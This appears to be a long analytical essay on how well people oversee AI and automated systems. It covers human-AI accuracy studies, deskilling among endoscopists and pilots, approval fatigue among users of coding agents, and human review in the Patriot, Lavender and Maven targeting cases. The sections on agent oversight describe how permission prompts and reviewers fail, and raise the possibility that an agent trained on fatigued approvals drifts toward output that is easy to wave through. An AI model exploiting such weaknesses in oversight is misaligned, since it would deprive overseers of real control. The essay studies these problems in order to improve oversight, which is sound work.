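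Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one research team. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55 per cent accurate, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were 81 per cent accurate, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. By the formula, people must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors on the bird task, even if they never changed a right answer to a wrong one. On the hotel task, they must have overridden at least 5 per cent of the AI's correct answers, and more if they corrected any of its errors.

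Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. Results could also differ between tasks because a weaker machine is easier to beat, but that can't explain the difference here, since the AI was equally accurate in both tasks. The difference must come from what the people did, which supports the suspicion, at least for this pair of tasks.

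In more than 95 per cent of the systems they analysed, a person made the final decision after input from an AI. The result is therefore mainly about review, and provides little evidence about other ways of dividing the work. Only three experiments gave people and machines separate subtasks in advance. The comparison with "the better of the two" is also easier to make after an experiment than before one, when an organisation may not know whether its staff or its software is better.

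The experiments may have given people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same literature, found that most of the experiments left out features that help people learn, such as telling participants how their decisions turned out. When studies combined this feedback with explanations from the AI, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone. With explanations but no feedback, they tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. This fits Kahneman and Klein's condition that intuition needs prompt, clear feedback, but the pattern comes from comparing different studies, so other differences between them could explain it.

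Most of the AI in those experiments was older software that predicts or classifies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots. The researchers used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few studies measured the AI by itself. The agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed work, so many of the studies probably tested models well behind those of late 2026. Stronger models would raise a, making it harder for a reviewer to add anything.

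In the newer analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different subtasks. A Swedish trial of breast screening, which Sánchez describes, shows that a well-designed combination can work outside the laboratory. The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44 per cent. However, the trial tested the whole screening process and did not measure how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes.

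People may also do better when they can discuss a problem with an AI than when it only gives them a verdict. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in dialogue with a language model. People alone got 55.5 per cent right, and the model GPT-4o alone got 71 per cent. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, to above the model's own score. People improved even on questions the model could not solve by itself.

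Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to 1,621 people who had received an AI's advice and explanation but could not reply. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. Perhaps people who can ask the AI to justify a step are more likely to discover its mistake than people who can only accept or reject its answer. The two datasets used different tasks and different people, so the dialogue may not explain the whole difference. Even if dialogue helps, an air-defence operator has little time for it.

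### Good advice that people ignore

The main worry so far has been that people follow bad advice, but they also reject good advice, which can do more harm when the machine is accurate. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave some of 50 physicians access to the language model GPT-4 while they worked through difficult written cases. Sánchez reports that their median score was 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for physicians with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians may have asked it poor questions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

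Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found the same reluctance in ten datasets covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, rearrest predictions and other yes-or-no judgements. People mostly kept their first answer when the AI disagreed. They switched only 34 per cent of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and kept their answer 80 per cent of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong.

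This and automation bias have a common cause, though they look like opposites. Berger and colleagues separate people's general willingness to take advice from their ability to tell right advice from wrong. A warning about automation bias may change only their willingness, in which case f and c rise or fall together. Only a better ability to tell right advice from wrong reliably improves the ratio between them, and people in these studies had too little of that ability.

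### Pooling instead of reviewing

Berger and colleagues propose an arrangement that doesn't require anyone to judge the machine's advice. A person and an AI assess the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers calculated from ten existing datasets that this would have beaten ordinary advice in every one, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

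On a yes-or-no question, this method overturns the machine only if both people independently disagree with it. If each person is right with probability h, and everyone's errors are independent, then c = h² and f = (1 − h)². If each person is right 80 per cent of the time, c is 0.64 and f is 0.04, a ratio of 16. If the machine is also right 80 per cent of the time, the joint accuracy is 89.6 per cent. If the machine is right 95 per cent of the time, the joint accuracy is 94.4 per cent, so even these two people would slightly reduce its accuracy.

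Pooling answers works because each one is separate evidence about the case. If a radiologist and an AI independently find the same tumour, their agreement is good evidence that it is there. If the radiologist agrees after seeing the AI's mark, her answer may be partly a copy of the AI's, and a hospital that counts it as a second opinion will be too confident.

In practice, people often make errors on the same cases. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47 per cent of the time. Pooling was still more accurate overall because tiebreakers backed the AI much more often when it was right. Compared with ordinary advice, pooling was 10.4 points more accurate on cases the AI got right and 11.9 points less accurate on cases it got wrong. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time, so in 100 cases pooling gained about eight correct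 decisions and lost nearly three. Ordinary advice would have been the better choice if letting a machine error through does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a correct answer.

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, applied pooling to open-ended diagnosis. They took 2,133 written cases with 40,762 sets of diagnoses from physicians, and gave the same cases to five language models. They combined the physicians' and models' ranked lists, giving more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses and to more accurate sources. The physicians never saw the models' answers. Mixed groups did better than physicians alone or models alone. Adding even one physician's diagnoses to those of any model improved accuracy, although most models were more accurate than the average physician.

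A less accurate member can help a group if it makes different mistakes. The correct diagnosis was missing from the model's list in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and an individual physician named it in 30 to 38 per cent of those. Because wrong answers tended to scatter over many diseases while right ones accumulated on the same one, the correct diagnosis rose to the top of the combined list. Zöller and colleagues caution that editors had chosen the cases partly for their educational value, so the gain in ordinary practice is probably smaller.

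The models also date from early 2024, and newer ones may leave less for physicians to add. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), five AI systems diagnosed 150 primary-care cases. All five put a wrong diagnosis first in eight cases, and in seven of those every physician did too. Eight cases are too few to settle how much physicians can still add. But when the study's specialised clinical system was wrong, in 27 cases, at least one of the other AI systems was right in 19 of them, so a hospital might be able to get a useful different opinion from another AI system.

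An army could also pool judgements, and could use a stricter rule under which the battery fires only if the software and two operators, working separately, all judge an aircraft hostile. If each operator is right 80 per cent of the time and they err independently, this rule would stop 96 per cent of the software's mistaken launches, but also 36 per cent of its justified ones. But two operators watching the same radar track do not err independently, so one operator with a line to civil air traffic controllers might be a better safeguard.

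## Does supervising a machine wear down the ability to supervise it?

The formula for joint accuracy treats a reviewer's skill as fixed. But she may have learned to recognise errors by doing the work herself, and once the machine does that work she gets less practice. Her correction rate could then fall for years while her employer keeps relying on it.

### What the operator loses

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of this problem, with examples from industrial plants and cockpits. She argued that designers often see operators as unreliable and try to replace them. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators the rest, which is mostly watching for trouble and taking over when it comes. But taking over requires skills that operators used to maintain through the routine work that is now automated.

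One of these is manual skill. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new temperature with a few well-timed adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots and keeps correcting. An operator who has only monitored the plant for years may have become a novice again. If the temperature swings after he takes over, he will struggle to tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or his own adjustments.

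The operator also forgets how the plant behaves, because people remember best what they use often. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice, since people acquire this kind of knowledge by trying it out and seeing whether it works. Many people who monitored automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have.

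Finally, the operator lacks an up-to-date sense of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who rushes to the controls when an alarm sounds has to act before he has developed that feel.

All of this matters most when something has gone wrong. That is usually why a person has to take over, and he then needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. If air-defence software mislabels one aircraft in 10,000, its operator will get almost no practice at catching such mistakes unless the army provides it.

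Bainbridge also thought some monitoring was impossible, because organisations install a computer that decides faster or better than people and then ask a person to check its decisions. Her view is too pessimistic if the person has other evidence. The air-defence operator can't redo the software's classification in 20 seconds, but she doesn't need to if the pilot answers the radio.

### Losing attention and losing skill

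A supervisor can fail without having lost any skill. Bainbridge cites vigilance research, going back to Norman Mackworth's work in 1950, which found that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

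Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If someone leaves a window open, a thermostat runs the boiler harder to keep the room at 20 degrees. Nobody notices until the boiler reaches its limit and the room goes cold. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

Endsley and Esin Kiris wrote in 1995 about the "out-of-the-loop performance problem", in which people perform poorly when they have to take over from a machine they have been watching. Mitchell and colleagues say this happens because people stop taking an active part, receive information passively, and lose situation awareness. This could happen to an expert on her first day with a new system.

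These problems need different remedies. A break can restore a tired operator's attention, and a good briefing can restore her understanding of the situation. If she has forgotten how to identify an aircraft, she needs practice.

### Endoscopists with and without AI

The best-known field evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres began using AI on some days to mark possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the change with those done without it in the three months after. The endoscopists found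 at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648).

These doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and they can hardly have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. If AI caused the decline, a change in attention seems more likely. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who come to rely on AI may be less motivated and less focused without it.

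But AI may not have caused the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the change to 1,382 after it, including those with AI. The later patients may have differed in ways other than age and sex, which the researchers adjusted for. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of the examination.

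The results from days with AI add to the doubt. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients on those days, below the 28.4 per cent they found before they had AI. That gap could be due to chance. If it is real, either the doctors' skills had declined by more than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. In it, 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

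| Group | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after it arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, on AI-free days |
| Norway, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after removal |
| Norway, inexperienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after removal |

The Norwegian figures are reassuring, but they do not rule out some harm. For the experienced group, the 95 per cent confidence interval includes a fall from 28 per cent to roughly 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish fall. Among the inexperienced doctors, ordinary improvement over about two years could have hidden a loss of skill.

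Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may also differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The effect may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill. Sánchez found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*). Werfelman's *Use It or Lose It* (2015) reports that the pilots still scanned their instruments and controlled the aircraft well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position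 without a map display, where "you have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," as Casner told Inside Science.

The experiment did not follow pilots over time, so it can't show how much skill each had lost. It does suggest that Bainbridge worried too much about manual skill but was right about the rest. That is a problem for supervision, because a reviewer rarely needs manual skill but does need to keep track of the situation and notice when the machine's output doesn't fit it.

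### Beneficiary and overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents bring these problems to a much wider group of people. The person using an agent wants it to finish the job but is also supposed to stop it if it goes wrong. A programmer who has promised a fix by five o'clock, for example, has a reason to approve the agent's next step that an independent inspector wouldn't have.

The agent also produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them, and keeps asking for permission. After enough harmless requests she stops paying close attention, which is called "approval fatigue". Running several agents at once probably makes this worse. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways such systems fail.

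Over a longer period, Mitchell and colleagues expect her to lose the knowledge she needs to judge the agent's work, because she does less of that work herself. They summarise the argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the training will favour that kind of output.

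Their position paper reports no new experiment, and the evidence for the steps in its argument is uneven. The double role and the constant requests are plain from how current products work. The evidence for approval fatigue is largely reports from users and developers. They infer lasting skill loss among people who supervise agents mostly from other activities. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that is weak evidence about whether a programmer gets worse at spotting a dangerous command. They present the feedback loop only as a possibility.

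### Fifty prompts later

Approval fatigue now has more direct support. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission. That figure proves little alone, because most of the requests are probably harmless. But Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced a request on screen with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

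The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer with a real database. People who click quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. But even the early rate is very low, and these testers had hardly had time to lose any skill.

An automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and Anthropic used this result to justify replacing most requests with the classifier. The company therefore had an interest in the outcome, and it doesn't report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in the experiment. Still, the testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, or about 5 per cent, so in this test a person would have added very little as a second check behind it.

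In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar change over months in 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of their reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second. Their comments on particular lines of code fell by 22 per cent from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects didn't rise, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

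Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, but they acknowledge that the agents may have started to write better code, which would also attract fewer comments. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would still have inspected the code as closely as before. That doesn't follow, because a reviewer with good reason to trust the code also has good reason to spend less time on it. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to measure how many faults the reviewers missed.

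### Approving less and interrupting more

Mitchell and colleagues anticipate the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence that people adapt anyway. New users of Claude Code let it run with no approvals at all in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. (A turn is a stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops.)

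Anthropic concludes that people supervise an agent differently as they gain experience. Beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it needs redirecting. The experienced users' approach is reasonable, and it counts against the idea that people simply stop paying attention as they grow used to an agent.

The figures don't show that experienced users supervise better, though. A beginner who refuses a request has intervened without interrupting anything, so experienced users may not intervene more overall. In 32 per cent of cases, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct the agent, and in 17 per cent they did so because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Someone can watch the agent's progress closely and still overlook a command that deletes the wrong files.

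Interrupting also works only for actions that take time or that the user can undo. A programmer can stop an agent halfway through rewriting a file and restore the old version, but she can't recall an email it has sent to a customer. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions its models took for business customers and other developers were irreversible, but approval in advance matters most for those actions.

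### Asking less often, and about plans

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 remedies but test none of them. One is to reserve the user's attention for decisions that need it, by setting limits within which the agent may act freely and letting software check whatever doesn't require judgement. Anthropic's experiment supports this, since people who had seen fewer requests caught more of the dangerous commands. The company also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. But people chose which to use, and may have chosen differently for different work.

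Claude Code has used the classifier by default for new sessions on most subscriptions since August 2026. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent can go back to asking the user. A user who has approved nothing all morning then has to catch up on the agent's work before judging its requests, just when something unusual is happening. This is the problem Bainbridge described, and a short account of what the agent has done and why the classifier blocked the actions would help, if the user has time to read it.

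Another option is to review a plan before the agent carries it out. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of plans, but only 3 per cent of requests for single actions. A plan is easier to judge because it shows what the actions are for. The higher rejection rate is still only weak evidence that reviewing plans improves safety, because users may reject a plan for being clumsy or misunderstanding what they wanted. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. A reviewer who approves a plan therefore needs to check the result as well, perhaps by reviewing all the changes together once the agent finishes a unit of work.

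### Independent information

A person who sees only the agent's summary can't tell whether it is accurate. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing such summaries with the raw log of what the agent did. They also want reviewers to record their own view before seeing the machine's, although this did not help the doctors who classified heart sounds with a failing AI. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, Bainbridge recommended that the computer make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. Coactive design similarly calls for machines to be observable.

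The best evidence that independent information helps a reviewer is indirect. Diagnoses pooled from doctors and models were more accurate than those of either alone, partly because the two made different mistakes. A second source helps a reviewer for the same reason. It can also make up for some lost skill. An air-defence operator who is out of practice at reading radar tracks can still understand a civil controller who tells her that the 9.40 flight is late.

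### Practice without the machine

Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that idea seemed "laughable". A simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. The pilots' results suggest adding mental work to such practice, because a pilot who flies by hand while a map shows her position is exercising the skill that lasts best.

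The Polish study raises a doubt about this remedy. After the AI arrived, the endoscopists still did 47 per cent of their colonoscopies (648 of 1,382) without it. If AI did cause the decline, this much unaided work didn't prevent it, perhaps because a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition include prompt feedback as well as practice. Unaided sessions would therefore probably help more if a colleague or the AI checked the recordings afterwards and showed the doctor what she had missed.

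### Changing who reviews

Yu and colleagues recommend rotation, so that no one person reviews too much of the agents' code, and rechecking when one reviewer has approved many submissions in a row. Mitchell and colleagues would also rotate people between work with AI and work without it. Neither paper tests these ideas. The vigilance research supports moving people off a screen where little happens after about half an hour, but each newcomer then has to learn what is going on. A control room could overlap its shifts by 15 minutes, as Bainbridge's operators did informally. Rotating code reviewers has a different drawback, because a replacement may not know an agent's typical mistakes as well as someone who has read hundreds of its submissions.

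Having someone who doesn't gain from approval do the review addresses the double role. The programmer with the five o'clock deadline would hand the agent's riskier steps to a colleague who has no stake in the deadline. The case for this rests on reasoning about incentives, not on experiments, and separation isn't enough by itself. Uber's reviewers were separate from the software and from the drivers it flagged, but the company couldn't show a court that the reviewers had influenced the decisions. The colleague also needs time for the job and a manager who doesn't count delays against her.

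### Planted errors

Airports test baggage screeners by occasionally showing them an X-ray image of a weapon in a bag that doesn't contain one. Mitchell and colleagues propose that organisations test reviewers the same way, by planting known errors in an agent's output. A reviewer who missed one would get a break, a different task or more training. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors can measure how attentive people are, but not that planting them regularly makes people more attentive.

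Bainbridge considered a related idea, making the computer fail more often on purpose, and thought it a mistake because operators would stop trusting the computer. She cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work. An employer could avoid some of the distrust by telling the reviewer, as soon as she answers, that the case was a test. The reviewer would then have no reason to blame the machine for it, and would get the quick feedback that her job otherwise lacks.

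Planting errors can still make people too suspicious. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 recommendations a week, of which one is wrong, and her employer adds ten planted errors. Suppose she then catches 80 per cent of real errors instead of 30, but wrongly rejects 1 per cent of correct recommendations instead of 0.5. On average, she catches half a real error more each week and rejects about five more correct recommendations. Planting is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than ten times as much harm as a wrong rejection. That is probably true for dangerous commands on a hospital's computers but not for a junk mail filter.

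Test results are also a form of surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. If managers use them to decide pay, reviewers will concentrate on recognising tests. The choice of errors also matters, because a crew that practises only on late airliners may get better only at handling those. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault they don't know about, and wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. An air-defence crew could practise deciding whom to call and what to ask when a label looks odd for an unfamiliar reason.

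## How much say have people had in automated targeting?

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army trained its Patriot air-defence crews largely in fixed drills. During the invasion, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft. The same five questions are useful for examining that case and two later ones. One is Israel's reported use of Lavender, software that rates how likely people in Gaza are to be militants. The other is the US military's use of the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and proposes targets, in the war on Iran that began in February 2026.

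| | Patriot, Iraq, 2003 | Lavender, Gaza, as insiders described it | Maven, Iran, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the machine do? | Classified objects in the air and, in automatic mode, fired at them | Rated people and produced names | Proposed and ranked targets, and helped choose weapons |
| What did the person see? | The computer's conclusions as icons | A name and a little supporting material | Intelligence on each target, in at least one case badly out of date |
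| How long did they have? | About a minute in one case | About 20 seconds, by one account | Not public |
| Could they refuse? | Yes, even after launch | Formally yes, under heavy pressure to approve | Formally yes |
| Who answered for the result? | An Army board recommended a reprimand for one officer | The military rejects the account | Nobody in public by late November 2026 |

### Two friendly aircraft

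The computer in a Patriot battery classifies whatever the radar detects and shows operators the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), who had more than 35 years of experience with the system, much of it as an Army psychologist, describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot and is therefore in the loop. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless the operator stops it, so the operator is on the loop.

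Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, where friendly aircraft also fly and objects are harder to tell apart. Hawley's early studies for the Army found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. That changed after crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to manage each step.

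On 22 March 2003 a battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing its crew of two. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had 60 seconds to decide whether to fire, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). That is three times as long as the operator at the invented battery has, but they had very little to check the classification against. Friendly aircraft are supposed to answer a coded radio signal, and the Tornado didn't. US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder on the aircraft and, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, said the battery's crew had fired "in perceived self-defense" and within its rules.

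The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, found that the identification system had generally performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. An aircraft's failure to answer is good evidence that it is hostile only if friendly aircraft nearly always answer. The board also found that a battery "can be very much alone", with weak links to other radars and sometimes to its own headquarters. A minute was long enough for the crew to ask someone else about the aircraft, but there may have been nobody who could help.

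The second shootdown happened after commanders had tried to give people more control. Hawley recounts that they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone took a second look. Then radar interference produced a false track that the software reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor looked for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

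The tactical director's order caused the launch, but he either didn't know or had forgotten that it would. Under the standby arrangement, every launch required a person's action, but nothing ensured that the person knew his action would cause a launch.

The Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 coalition flights and nine enemy ballistic missiles that Patriot batteries engaged. The two mistaken shootdowns therefore amounted to about one in 20,000 flights, but 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 engagements, because there were so few real missiles to shoot at. The software may have made further errors that crews caught, and many of the flights never came near a battery. Telling a crew that the software was almost always right would have been true of aircraft in general, but badly misleading about the few objects that the software called hostile.

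According to the Defense Science Board, the Army ran its Patriot batteries in a largely automatic way and trained operators to trust the software, which suited heavy missile attacks. Hawley adds that after 1991 the Army used less experienced crews and trained them less. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its operators are allowed to do. He had warned the Army about this in 1992, in an early version of *The Human Side of Automation*, so he has some stake in this explanation. But the Defense Science Board reached much the same conclusion and called for more operator control over the battery.

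An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight, because the board thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight, since both crews did what the Army had trained them to do. On his account, the officer comes close to being a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for other people's choices about modes and training.

After Patriot shot down the F-18, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive before crews can get permission, so the change in effect removed Patriot from combat. The Army later taught crews to question the software's labels, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were still too short and that similar errors recurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

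### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), published by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine with the Hebrew site Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described software that rated most of Gaza's population by how likely each person was to belong to an armed group, and that produced the names of potential targets. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and sources said the main check was whether the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women fighters. They also said the military knew from a sample that about one name in ten was wrong.

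If so, the check could catch only a small share of the errors. Of 1,000 names, around 100 would be wrong. Suppose 10 of those were women and the other 90 were men whom the software had confused with militants, or who had only loose links to them. A reviewer who checked only sex would reject the 10 women and approve the 90 men, however careful he was. More time would not have helped much unless he also had other information to check.

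The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The first claim is hard to reconcile with a Washington Institute analysis by Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer. *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* lists Lavender among Israeli systems that combine intelligence and generate target recommendations. The military may well have required independent examination, but that doesn't show that officers followed the requirement. An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief repeats the +972 report's claim that lower-level operators were under extreme pressure to strike quickly, and concludes that they were "signing off" on lists they couldn't assess.

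The six officers can describe their own work but may not know how typical it was, and their anonymity makes them hard to question. The military could settle part of the dispute by publishing how long reviewers had each file open and how many names they rejected. Since one name in ten was wrong, a very low rejection rate would show that reviewers approved most of the wrong names.

### A thousand targets in a day

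US officials credited Maven, a decision-support system, with identifying top-priority targets in Iran and helping to choose weapons for them, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Staff plan strikes in Maven by clicking, dragging and dropping, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. Anthropic's language model Claude works alongside it. Claude helps to pick out points of interest for intelligence officers but doesn't create targets directly, according to The New York Times (2026).

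*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) recounts that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war. That is one every 86 seconds. Each target would have received 86 seconds of human attention only if a single team reviewed all of them, one after another, on the day. If *n* teams worked in parallel around the clock, each had at most 86*n* seconds per target. They had more if they started before the war, as planners of a surprise attack presumably do. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that they spread the work over 30 days.

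| Review teams | Most time per target, all reviewed in 24 hours | Most time per target, reviewed over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 43 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 7 hours |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 3 days |

The Pentagon has not published the number of teams or when they began. Without both, the strike rate doesn't show whether they glanced at each target or studied it for days. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor quotes, calls operators' time to review targets "exceedingly small". He may be right, but this doesn't follow from the figure of 1,000. The pace also dropped. The Washington Institute gives a total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes.

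The average time spent per target can also obscure large differences between targets. A staff might spend a day on a command bunker and half a minute on a warehouse that had been on the list for ten years. The warehouse might need the closer look, since more could have changed around it.

### The school in Minab

One of the places hit on the first morning was a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Airwars (2026), which records civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children, and Iranian state media reported 182.

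Early findings from a US military investigation pointed to American responsibility for the school strike in Iran and to outdated targeting data. The school appears to have once been part of the base. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that satellite images showed walls and a separate entrance added since then, and that there was a fair amount of public information about the school. Reviewers with only the old data would have had little reason to doubt that the building was military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, adds that the military missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school, and describes flaws in the databases behind the target lists.

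People disagree about how much AI contributed to it. Press accounts that O'Connor summarises blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that a common kind of human error probably was. Semafor's sources also blamed people. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

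These accounts are more compatible than they seem, because software can work exactly as designed on a ten-year-old record and pass on the mistake faster than staff with paper files would have. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm whom O'Connor quotes, says that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up this type of error. The Pentagon has not released the details needed to tell whether that happened in Minab, such as who last looked at the entry and what information they had.

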